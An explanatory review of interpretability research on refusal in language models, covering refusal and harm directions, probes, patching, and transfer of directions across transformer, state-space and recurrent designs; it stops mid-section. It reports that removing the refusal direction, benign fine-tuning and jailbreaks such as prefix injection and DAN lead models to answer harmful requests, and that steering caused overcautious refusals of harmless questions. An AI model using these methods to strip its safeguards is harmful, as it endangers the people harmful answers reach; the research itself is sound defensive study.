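# Does architecture or training determine how language models represent safety?

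## How refusal and harm judgments are located inside a language model

Developers train chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma to refuse some requests, such as help with a robbery, and to answer others, such as a request for a cake recipe. Researchers have found one signal inside these networks that tracks whether a request is harmful and another that tracks whether the model is about to refuse it. They agree less on why the signals take the form they do. The cause could be the network's design, the text it learned from, the method used to train it to refuse, or its size.

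In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for instructions on how to rob a bank. It answered "I can't fulfill that request." Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, would very probably have refused too, since it complied with 3.1 percent of 288 harmful test requests, compared with 0.7 percent for Llama. Two such refusals look alike to a user, but someone with access to both networks can investigate whether the same internal steps produced them, and why the steps match or differ.

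### What can differ between two models

Architecture means the network's design: how many layers it has, what each layer contains, and how information passes from one word to another. It does not include what the network learns. A dense model sends every word through all of its blocks. Some recent models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each word through only a few of many parallel blocks.

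The training recipe is everything the developer did to set the weights, the numbers the network computes with. It includes the pretraining text, the later training examples, the objective at each stage and the order of the stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimization often follows, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

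A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name. Its members share much of their architecture and training recipe. Scale is the number of weights, so "8B" in a model's name means eight billion weights. Released models rarely differ in only one of architecture, training or scale.

| Comparison | Architecture | Training recipe | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two families at one size | differs | differs | about equal |
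| Two sizes in one family | similar design, more or wider layers | mostly shared | differs |
| A base model and its own chat version | same | chat version adds post-training | same |

Going from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B therefore changes the architecture and the whole recipe together, and only the scale stays put.

Chance also affects which jailbreaks work on a model, so two models with the same architecture and training recipe can fail on different prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1B base models that shared an architecture. Other researchers had pretrained these models on 25 different datasets, using three random seeds for each dataset; the seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues compared which of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests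 worded to get past a refusal) each model failed to refuse. These failures correlated at 0.984 between two chat models built from the same pretraining run. Between two runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, only slightly more than the 0.779 between runs on different data.

### The residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then an MLP block (a small network of its own) processes what has gathered at that one position. For a vector x, one layer computes:

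x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

A chat template adds a few tokens before and after the user's request, and the closing tokens mark the start of the assistant's turn. Research on refusal often examines two positions. At the last token of the request, the model has processed the whole request but is not yet generating its answer. At the last token of the template, it computes the first token of its answer.

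### Finding a direction and testing it

The usual way to find a refusal signal is a subtraction, the difference in means. A researcher picks one layer and one token position, runs the model on a set of harmful prompts, and averages the activations there. The same run on harmless prompts gives a second average. Then:

r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5), and two harmless prompts give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing r by its length gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). To score how far an activation extends along r, we multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the unit vector and add the results. The harmful mean scores 7 and the harmless mean scores 2.

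Topic, wording and grammar vary within both sets of prompts, so their effects largely average out. Any systematic difference between the sets remains in r, even an unintended one. If the harmful prompts all happened to be shorter, r would partly reflect prompt length.

A gap between 7 and 2 shows that the two sets differ along r, but not that later layers use the difference. Researchers test this by changing activations while the model runs, in two ways. The removal test takes out the part of an activation that lies along r, so that (5, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero. If the model stops refusing harmful requests, refusal depended on that component. The addition test adds r to the activation of a harmless prompt, so that (3, 0) becomes (6, 4), the same activation as one of the harmful prompts. If the model now refuses the harmless request, the added component was enough to cause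 a refusal. A vector that passes such tests is called a refusal direction. The harmless prompts score 2 on average, and the activation left after removal is some distance from all of them, so removal does not give a harmful request the activation of a harmless one.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran both tests on 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and most later work starts from their result. The last column below shows how far through the network their best direction was, as a share of the layers.

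| Family | Sizes | Method of safety training | Depth of the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 1.8B, 7B, 14B, 72B | fine-tuning | 53–78% |
| Yi | 6B, 34B | fine-tuning | about 62% |
| Gemma | 2B, 7B | preference optimization | 50–56% |
| Llama 2 | 7B, 13B, 70B | preference optimization | 26–65% |
| Llama 3 | 8B, 70B | preference optimization | 31–38% |

For each of 13 models, researchers computed candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, kept the most effective one, and measured its effect on 100 new instructions of each kind. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests in every model, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.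 Most other abilities barely changed, but all 13 models' scores fell by between 1.0 and 5.9 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

The same simple measurement worked across five model families, a fortyfold range of scale and two broad methods of safety training, which is good evidence that something about refusal is common to all of them. How much they share is less clear. The depths in the table vary a good deal, but Arditi and colleagues used rules of thumb to pick each direction from many candidates, so each depth shows where the best candidate was, and other depths might also have worked. Each family also used only one method of safety training, so the table cannot separate the effect of the method from the effects of everything else about the family.

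The models also behaved differently after the direction was removed. Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9 percent of 159 test requests without a system prompt (a block of standing instructions), but to only 22.6 percent with its default one, which contains explicit safety rules. System prompts made little difference to Qwen 7B, which gave harmful answers to 74.8 percent of requests without one, 79.2 percent with its own, and 75.5 percent with Llama's. Something in Llama 2 could still limit harmful answers without the direction, and Qwen seems to have had no equivalent.

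The basic result has held up on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) repeats the two tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B as a routine check, and again finds that removing the direction lowers the refusal rate and adding it raises the rate. The claim that refusal depends on a single direction has held up less well. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) both find that more than one direction is involved.

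### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The "refusal direction" is named for what the vector does in experiments. Arditi and colleagues noted that it might instead represent "harm" or "danger". Their data could not settle this because the models refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones, so a vector from one group's average to the other's mixes harmfulness with refusal.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a model's errors to separate harm recognition, the internal signal that a request is harmful, from the decision to refuse. They collected harmful requests that the model had accepted and harmless requests that it had refused, and checked whether the activations for these requests were closer to those for normal refusals or normal answers. At the last token of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests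 were close to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the template, they were close to those for other accepted requests. Harm recognition thus appears at the end of the request, and the decision to refuse appears a few tokens later.

The difference in means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues report that its cosine with the refusal direction is about 0.1 in Llama 2, which means the two directions are nearly at right angles. But adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that effect alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

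Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the question. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether this could cause harm. The model normally answered "No." Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly," but adding the refusal direction did not. When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model normally answered "Certainly," and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No."

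In the bomb case, a vector that raised the model's estimate of harm should have kept the answer at "Certainly," but the refusal direction pushed it toward a negative word. A reader on the forum LessWrong, discussing *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it, and asked whether the vector really mediates refusal. The researchers granted that "refusal" is mainly a functional name and that the vector may work in a shallow way, by eliciting the words that refusals contain. The experiment is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction represents a judgment about harm, but it does not establish whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or just a tendency to begin with "Sorry."

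The separation between the two signals varies by layer and by model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between them at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B it peaks around layer 12 and drops in the late layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no peak in the middle. But a comparison of five model families, each at one chosen layer, found the signals most separate in Llama and Gemma and less separate in Qwen and Mistral. Chua and colleagues also found that the two signals are closer together in Qwen than in Llama while the model writes its answer. They list this among "architecture-level differences" but attribute it to pretraining and post-training. Papers in this literature often use "architecture" for any difference between two named models, which obscures whether the difference comes from architecture or training.

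### Reading a signal and showing that it matters

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability, such as the probability that a prompt is harmful. The standard measure of a probe's performance is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.0.

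A high probe score does not by itself show that the model relies on the signal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, lists several interpretations of good probe performance and finds some better supported than others.

For example, Cao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct further on 1,600 ordinary instruction examples, none of them about crime, and the model began to answer the bank robbery request it had previously refused. The same amount of training on school mathematics problems left the refusal in place. To see what had changed inside the model, they fitted probes on the original version, froze them, and applied them to the further-trained versions. A frozen probe tests whether the old signal still has its old form,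 whereas a newly fitted one would show only that the information survives somewhere in the model.

They did this for 138 further-trained versions of eight chat models from five families. At the last token of the request, the frozen probes separated harmful from harmless requests in every version with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, even in a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. But at the last token of the template, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank to a median of 0.38 of its original size where refusal had weakened, compared with 0.87 where refusal had held. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the average harmful one, the bank robbery request's score at this token fell from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on the instruction examples, but was still 1.01 after training on the mathematics.

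Some of that shrinkage comes with any further training. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost part of its separation at the template's last token. But the harm signal followed refusal much more closely. Across the 138 versions, the more a model's compliance with harmful requests rose, the less of the gap remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). This correlation does not prove that the shrinking gap caused the compliance, but the results do show that a model can comply with harmful requests while carrying a nearly perfect signal of harm.

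A harm probe's AUROC near 1.0 may also partly reflect an easy test, because the harmful and harmless prompts in common test sets differ in vocabulary as well as in harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harm probes on an independent set of prompts and found that they flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a single component causes a behavior. *PatchLens* (2026), written for non-specialists, explains the method with landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome." The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one saved activation pasted in at the same layer and position. If the answer moves toward "Paris," that activation carried the information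 about the landmark. For refusal, the pair would be a harmful request and a harmless one that differs from it by a word or two.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of the paste changes what the test can show. Pasting from a refused prompt into an answered one tests whether a component is sufficient to cause refusal, and pasting the other way tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If two attention heads can each trigger a refusal alone, knocking out one has no effect, so a search for necessary parts misses both. A search for sufficient parts misses them if refusal requires both heads, because restoring only one has no effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of method and metric can also change the findings. Two research groups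 may therefore report different refusal circuits (the sets of heads and MLP blocks whose outputs cause a refusal) because they ran different tests on similar networks.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, used probes and patching to find which components recognize harm and which produce refusal. They studied 18 chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, along with the base model of each. In all 36 models, probes detected harm more easily from the output of attention than from that of the MLP blocks, especially in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, the MLP blocks did more than attention to raise the model's preference for refusal words over compliance words, mostly near the end of the network. Altering early attention changed the model's preference for refusal, and resetting the later MLP blocks to their original outputs reversed much more of that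 change than resetting later attention did. These results suggest that attention gathers information about harm in the early layers and MLP blocks turn it into refusal in the later ones.

Patching can also test what information a model uses when it decides whether to refuse. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) worked mainly with OLMo-3, an open model, and swapped increasingly large portions of its moral representation between the requests in 42 matched pairs. Swapping larger portions had a greater effect on the model's judgments of right and wrong. Its refusals responded to a single direction for harm, but swapping more than that had no further effect, and about three-quarters of what drove them lay outside the moral representation. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore relies on a narrow harm signal and makes little use of the model's wider representation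 of right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same kind of swap showed that refusal drew broadly on moral content.

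## The view that different architectures learn the same safety representation

OLMo-3 and Llama may differ only in the details of a shared mechanism. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) argues that refusal is the same function in every architecture, and that a network's design affects only where the signal is easiest to read. Llama, Qwen and Gemma are all transformers, which use attention to carry information between tokens. Bosco and Srinivasan computed a refusal direction in a transformer, translated it into models that use other mechanisms, and removed it. Those models then answered harmful requests that they normally refuse.

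### The convergence hypothesis

The argument builds on a broader hypothesis that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They reason that images and text are both projections of one underlying world, so a network that models either well enough has to recover that world's structure. They expect larger models and more varied data to bring representations closer together, and they report growing similarity across architectures. If they are right, capable models may also represent harm in similar ways.

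Recent tests support a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that common similarity scores rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Wider networks match more by chance when the sample is small, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to search for a good match. To correct for this, the paper repeatedly shuffled the samples in one network and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. Across 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models' representations still increasingly matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) likewise found only coarse agreement between images and text,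 and no further gains from recent language models.

Two language models that learned from similar text should be easier to match than a vision model and a language model. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention. Both models were trained on the same text, the Pile, with the same tokenizer, so the comparison varied the architecture while holding the data fixed. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break each activation down into a few active features, many of which a person can interpret. For each Pythia feature, they then searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

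| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Two Pythia models with different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Two autoencoders trained on one Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture reduced the similarity between the models' features only slightly more than changing the random seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features usually correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8, and a feature for harmful requests would presumably be complex. Neither model had been trained to refuse requests.

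Other comparisons of the two designs have produced mixed results. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, found no systematic divergence between Mamba-130M and an even smaller Pythia model. But *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5 percent of features transfer between Mamba and a transformer, even though their activations are highly similar. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do converge, but in a way that depends on their architecture. By one measure, three models that read only from left to right were more like each other than like FLAN-T5's encoder, in which each token can also draw on later ones. Because the evidence on general similarity is so uncertain, it can't establish whether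 different architectures represent refusal in the same way, and refusal has to be tested separately.

### Passing information without attention

In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier token, so the model has to store information about all of them. A state-space model instead compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state, which it updates at every token. Bosco and Srinivasan worked mainly with Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues reported in *Falcon Mamba* (2024) that the model matched or beat leading transformers of its size on a standard set of benchmarks, so a model without attention can still be capable by 2024 standards.

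Each of Falcon-Mamba's 64 layers takes an input x at token t, updates a state h, and produces an output y:

h_t = exp(Δ_t A) h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t + D x_t

Training fixes A and D, but the model computes Δ, B and C anew for each token, so what it keeps can depend on the input. The step size Δ controls how strongly the current token changes the state. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1. A step of 0.1 keeps about 90 percent of the old state and adds a tenth of the new input. A step of 2 keeps about 14 percent of the old state and adds twice the new input, so the current token largely replaces what came before. B determines how the input enters the state, C determines how the layer reads the state, and the term D x_t adds the current input directly to the output.

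RWKV-6 is a recurrent model, which also carries a state forward but uses different formulas. It blends each token's vector with the previous token's, an operation called token shift. Each layer has a time-mix block, which carries older information forward in the state, and a channel-mix block, which does similar work to an MLP block. Zamba2-7B is a hybrid built mostly from a newer version of Mamba's layers, with attention at 13 of its 81 layers.

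Like transformers, these models all predict the next token and have a residual stream. Researchers can therefore compute a difference in means in any of them, but comparing them tests only some of what "architecture" covers, mainly how information passes between tokens.

### Aligning two models with a rotation

Two models could hold the same representation in different coordinates. The first number in a Llama activation doesn't correspond to the first number in a Falcon-Mamba activation. Bosco and Srinivasan compared the two models' refusal directions directly and found them nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 0.01. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes ideal convergence as the case where two models' spaces differ only by a rotation. Bosco and Srinivasan tested for this kind of match.

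The procedure starts by running both models on the same prompts. Let X hold the activations from the first model, with one row per prompt, and let Y hold those from the second model in the same order. The best rotation W is the one that brings X as close as possible to Y:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖, subject to WᵀW = I

Here ‖·‖ is the overall size of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The condition WᵀW = I means that W preserves all lengths and angles, so it can turn or reflect the space but not stretch it. The solution, known as the orthogonal Procrustes solution, uses the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular axes, and another rotation:

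XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

W = UVᵀ

The stretches are in Σ, and the solution leaves them out. To see why this works, expand the squared distance:

‖XW − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 trace(WᵀXᵀY)

The first two terms do not depend on W, because a rotation leaves the size of X unchanged. The best W therefore maximizes the trace. The largest possible trace is the sum of the singular values in Σ, and W = UVᵀ reaches it.

Suppose two prompts have activations (3, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (0, 3) and (−1, 0) in the second. Then XᵀY has rows (0, 9) and (−1, 0), with stretches of 9 and 1. Replacing both stretches with 1 gives a W with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). This W is a quarter turn that maps both of the first model's activations exactly onto the second model's.

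If the second model's activations are instead (6, 3) and (4, 2), they point the same way, while the first model's are at right angles, so no rotation can fit them. An unrestricted linear map with rows (2, 1) and (4, 2) fits them perfectly, even though the two models arrange the prompts differently. Such a map can also fit dissimilar activations when they have thousands of dimensions and there are only a few hundred prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan also fitted a flexible map of this sort, and it could turn a random direction from the first model into one with a cosine of up to 0.515 with the second model's refusal direction. A good fit from a flexible map is therefore weak evidence that two models share anything.

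A rotation is a stricter test, but a rotation can always be found that maps one given direction onto another. Aligning two refusal directions therefore proves little unless the same rotation also works for other activations. Bosco and Srinivasan fitted each rotation on 150 to 250 prompts in a space of about 4,096 dimensions, which leaves most of the rotation undetermined.

They also had to rescale the activations so that every dimension in each model had the same average and spread. Without this step, the rotated refusal direction from Llama had a cosine of only 0.68 with Falcon-Mamba's own, the one from Mistral-7B had a cosine of 0.35, and removing either barely affected refusals. With rescaling, the cosines rose to 0.998. Each model is rescaled separately, so this step cannot by itself match one model's harm direction to the other's. But it stretches the space, which a rotation cannot do,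 so matching the two models takes more than a rotation.

### Transferring a harm probe

Bosco and Srinivasan trained a harm probe on Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's space, and tested it on new prompts. The rotated probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. It also scored 1.00 on pairs of requests matched for length and sentence structure, so it was not simply detecting differences in style.

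Scores at the ceiling cannot show how closely two probes agree. For a harder test, Bosco and Srinivasan used XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful, such as questions that use a violent word in an innocent sense. They fitted the probes and the rotation on seven of the eight categories and tested them on the eighth, repeating this for each category. The hardest category was discrimination, on which Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the transferred one 0.75. Across all eight categories, both probes averaged 0.95, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99.

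Bosco and Srinivasan fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing Llama's activation for one request with Falcon-Mamba's activation for a different one. The transferred probe's AUROC fell to 0.33, worse than guessing. Probes from Llama also reached 1.00 in RWKV-6 and Zamba2 with matched prompts, against 0.43 and 0.52 with mismatched ones. The probe therefore transfers because the two models respond to the same requests in corresponding ways, not because of the chance agreement that Gröger and colleagues found in wide networks with small samples.

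It is less certain how detailed the correspondence is. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a map that had found only Falcon-Mamba's refusal direction would not contain information about which categories were hard for Falcon-Mamba. But such a map would produce almost the same probe as Falcon-Mamba's own, so both probes would do poorly on the same categories. The control with mismatched prompts does not settle the matter either, because shuffling can pair harmful requests with harmless ones and so destroy the basic distinction along with any finer structure. A stronger control would mismatch prompts only within the harmful group and within the harmless group. If the probe still transferred, the models might share little more than a split between the two groups.

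A test with few labels gives some evidence of finer structure. Bosco and Srinivasan used 64 labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba both to compute a harm direction directly and to fit a map that brought over a direction from Llama, where they had many more labels. They tested both directions on a category of harm missing from the 64 prompts. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the direction from Llama caught 74.2 percent of harmful requests and the one computed directly caught 62.8 percent. Llama's direction apparently carried information about kinds of harm that the 64 prompts did not cover. However, this test used the flexible map, so it shows that the information is useful in Falcon-Mamba but not that the two spaces have the same shape.

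### Removing the transferred direction

To test whether the models use the representation they share, Bosco and Srinivasan also removed the rotated refusal direction while each model answered plain harmful requests. The table gives the proportion of requests that got an unsafe answer, as judged by Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text. For the last column, they applied the same rotation to a random direction and then removed any component along the target model's refusal direction.

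| Model and place of removal | Source of the direction | Nothing removed | Refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Llama | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| Falcon-Mamba, block output | Mistral | 10.5% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| RWKV-6, time-mix output | Llama | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba output | Llama | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention output | Llama | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

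The Falcon-Mamba result is the clearest. Removing the model's own direction raised unsafe answers to 41.5 percent. Removing the direction computed in Llama had about the same effect, and removing a random direction had no effect. The answers were also coherent. In this model, at least, a direction computed in a transformer captures something that refusal depends on.

In RWKV-6, removing a random direction raised the share of unsafe answers from 3.0 to 32.3 percent, so more than half of the apparent effect could come simply from disturbing the network. Two human raters who read a sample of the answers found a wider gap between the two directions. They judged 17 of 28 answers (60.7 percent) unsafe after the refusal direction was removed, and 1 of 17 (5.9 percent) after the random one was. Llama Guard may therefore have labeled some harmless answers unsafe, but a sample of 17 is too small to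 replace the main result. Refusal in RWKV-6 seems to depend on the transferred direction, but the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

The two sites in Zamba2 gave very different results. At the Mamba output, the effect depended on the strength of the intervention. At the first strength Bosco and Srinivasan tried, the random direction produced 85 percent unsafe answers and much of the text was incoherent, so they could not tell a loss of refusal from general damage. They then reduced the strength until most answers were coherent, which gave the figures in the table. At a still lower strength, every answer was coherent and the gap remained large, with 60 percent unsafe answers against 5 percent for the random direction. At the attention output, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that most of Zamba2's refusal signal builds up in its Mamba layers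 because it has many more of them than attention layers, but they did not test this directly.

Transfer from other designs into transformers is less well established. With the flexible map, removing a direction taken from Falcon-Mamba raised unsafe answers in Llama from 2.5 to 79.0 percent, against 8.0 percent for a random direction. With the rotation, removing Falcon-Mamba's direction from Mistral produced 92.5 percent unsafe answers, but only 3 percent of those answers were coherent, and Bosco and Srinivasan do not count this as evidence. The strict version of the causal test has therefore worked only from transformers into other designs.

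*Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (Cristofano, 2026) also reports that refusal directions transfer between model families, including from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model.

### Where each design exposes the direction

Bosco and Srinivasan found that a refusal direction is easier to measure in what a layer has just computed, before the model adds it to the residual stream. They call this point the write site, and it differs by design:

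| Design | Example | Where they measured the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | attention output |
| State-space model | Falcon-Mamba-7B | block output |
| Recurrent model | RWKV-6 | time-mix output |
| Hybrid | Zamba2-7B | attention output or Mamba output |

They tested these directions by amplifying them. When a probe detected a harmful request, they added the model's own refusal direction to its activations while it wrote the answer. The requests used a jailbreak called prefix injection, which pushes a model to begin its answer by agreeing. Amplification reduced unsafe answers from 98 to 5 percent in Falcon-Mamba, from 98 to 14 percent in Mistral, and from 25 percent to none in Llama. In Zamba2, unsafe answers fell from 31.7 percent to none when the direction was added at the attention output, and to 5 percent when it was added at the Mamba output. In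 RWKV-6, they fell from 47.5 to 27.5 percent of 40 requests, a drop that could be due to chance. As a defence, amplification did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the probe fired, and it covered only the first 64 tokens of an answer. When Falcon-Mamba wrote 256 tokens, most of the amplified text became incoherent.

Bosco and Srinivasan varied where they measured a direction and where they added it, keeping the strength constant, to separate the effects of the two locations. The table shows unsafe answers under the same jailbreak.

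| Direction measured at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| write site | write site | 6% | 15% |
| write site | residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| residual stream | residual stream | 100% | 48% |

A direction measured at the write site worked about equally well whether it was added there or in the residual stream. In Falcon-Mamba, the two are equivalent because each block adds only its own output to the residual stream, so adding a vector just before or just after that step gives the same sum. But a direction measured in the residual stream failed. In Falcon-Mamba, it produced broken text, which Llama Guard scored as unsafe.

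Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that a layer's new contribution is easier to steer with because the residual stream mixes it with the output of every earlier layer. The advantage does not come from combining information across tokens. In both transformers, a direction measured at the output of an MLP block, which processes each token separately, also restored refusal. In Falcon-Mamba, even the D x_t term, which carries nothing from earlier tokens, reduced unsafe answers from 100 to 17.5 percent, although it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests.

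This seems to conflict with Arditi and colleagues, who measured refusal directions in the residual stream of 13 transformers and used them successfully. Part of the explanation is how strongly the activations are pushed along the direction. In Llama, a weak push along a direction from the residual stream cut unsafe answers from 27.5 to 7.5 percent with no loss of coherence, but doubling the push began to break the text. In RWKV-6, pushing the residual stream had no effect even at four times the size of its own activations. Measuring at the write site gives a wider range of usable strengths, which matters more for amplifying refusal than for detecting harm. Bosco and Srinivasan, for instance, transferred a direction from Llama's residual stream to RWKV-6 by fitting the rotation to RWKV-6's time-mix output.

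If the pattern holds, architecture affects refusal in one practical way. Someone moving a safety tool from Llama to a state-space model can keep the method and much of the learned direction, but has to work out where to measure that direction in the new model and how strongly to apply it.

### Whether shared data explains the match

Bosco and Srinivasan's results are good evidence that refusal does not require attention, but weaker evidence that every capable model learns to refuse. Codestral-Mamba, a 7B state-space model for writing code, had little safety training and rarely refuses. A probe on its activations separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 1.00. Yet amplifying its refusal direction never made it refuse, and stronger amplification only garbled its text. Base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion weights also contain a readable harm signal. Harm recognition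 thus appears in models of many designs and sizes, while refusal also depends on safety training.

Models that share a direction can also differ in which requests activate it. Bosco and Srinivasan tested a jailbreak that tells the model to play a character called DAN ("Do Anything Now"). Their harm detectors for Llama and Mistral still flagged every harmful request. The RWKV-6 detector flagged every harmful request without the jailbreak but none with it. A detector carried over from Llama failed on the same prompts in RWKV-6, so the problem was in how RWKV-6 represented them. It is unknown whether the model's architecture or its training was responsible, because this was the only safety-trained RWKV-6 model available.

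The other designs are also represented by only a few models. The two state-space models that refused reliably, Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba, both belong to the Falcon series. The causal test covered only one hybrid, a Zamba2 model. A smaller Zamba2 was included only in the amplification test, where unsafe answers fell from 98.3 to 81.7 percent. With so few examples of each design, a quirk of one developer's training could look like a property of the architecture, and a real effect of architecture could go unnoticed.

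The larger problem is that these models probably learned from much of the same text. Zuo and colleagues report that Falcon-Mamba was trained mainly on RefinedWeb, a filtered collection of public web pages, with additions from sources such as Reddit, Stack Exchange and public code. Llama and Mistral very likely learned from many of the same pages. The examples developers use to teach refusal may overlap too, since some collections are public and refusals tend to follow a few stock forms. Two networks with different architectures could then share a refusal direction because they had seen similar descriptions of harm and similar apologies. If so, the transfer from Llama to Falcon-Mamba would be evidence that training data shapes the representation, and models trained on very different text might not share the direction.

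Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia and Mamba held the training text fixed and found that design made little difference to most features. It did not test how much different text would change the features, and it involved no refusal training. An experiment could address both gaps by training a transformer, a state-space model and a recurrent model on the same text, giving them the same safety training, and then repeating the process with different text and different refusal examples. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes a set of models with these three designs, trained for that study to compare how they predict words, so part of the groundwork exists. If refusal directions transferred well between designs but poorly between datasets, shared data would be the better explanation for what Bosco and Srinivasan found.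 If they transferred well in both cases, the claim that capable models converge on one safety representation would be much stronger.

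## The view that the architecture or base model shapes how refusal is computed

Two networks can share a refusal direction but compute it with different components. On this view, the architecture or the base model determines which components compute refusal and when they act. Safety training is short compared with pretraining, so it probably builds refusal from circuits the base model already has, and a different base model would have different circuits.

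Chang and colleagues found that which jailbreaks worked depended more on the pretraining run than on the pretraining data, which fits the claim that the base model shapes how refusal is computed. But their models all shared an architecture, so the comparison cannot show whether architecture matters. Models that depart from the standard transformer offer better evidence on that question. These include mixture-of-experts models, diffusion language models, and the state-space models that Bosco and Srinivasan studied.

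### Refusal in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, several parallel blocks called experts replace the single MLP block in a layer. For each token, a router gives every expert a probability p and keeps the highest few. For an incoming vector x, the experts together add:

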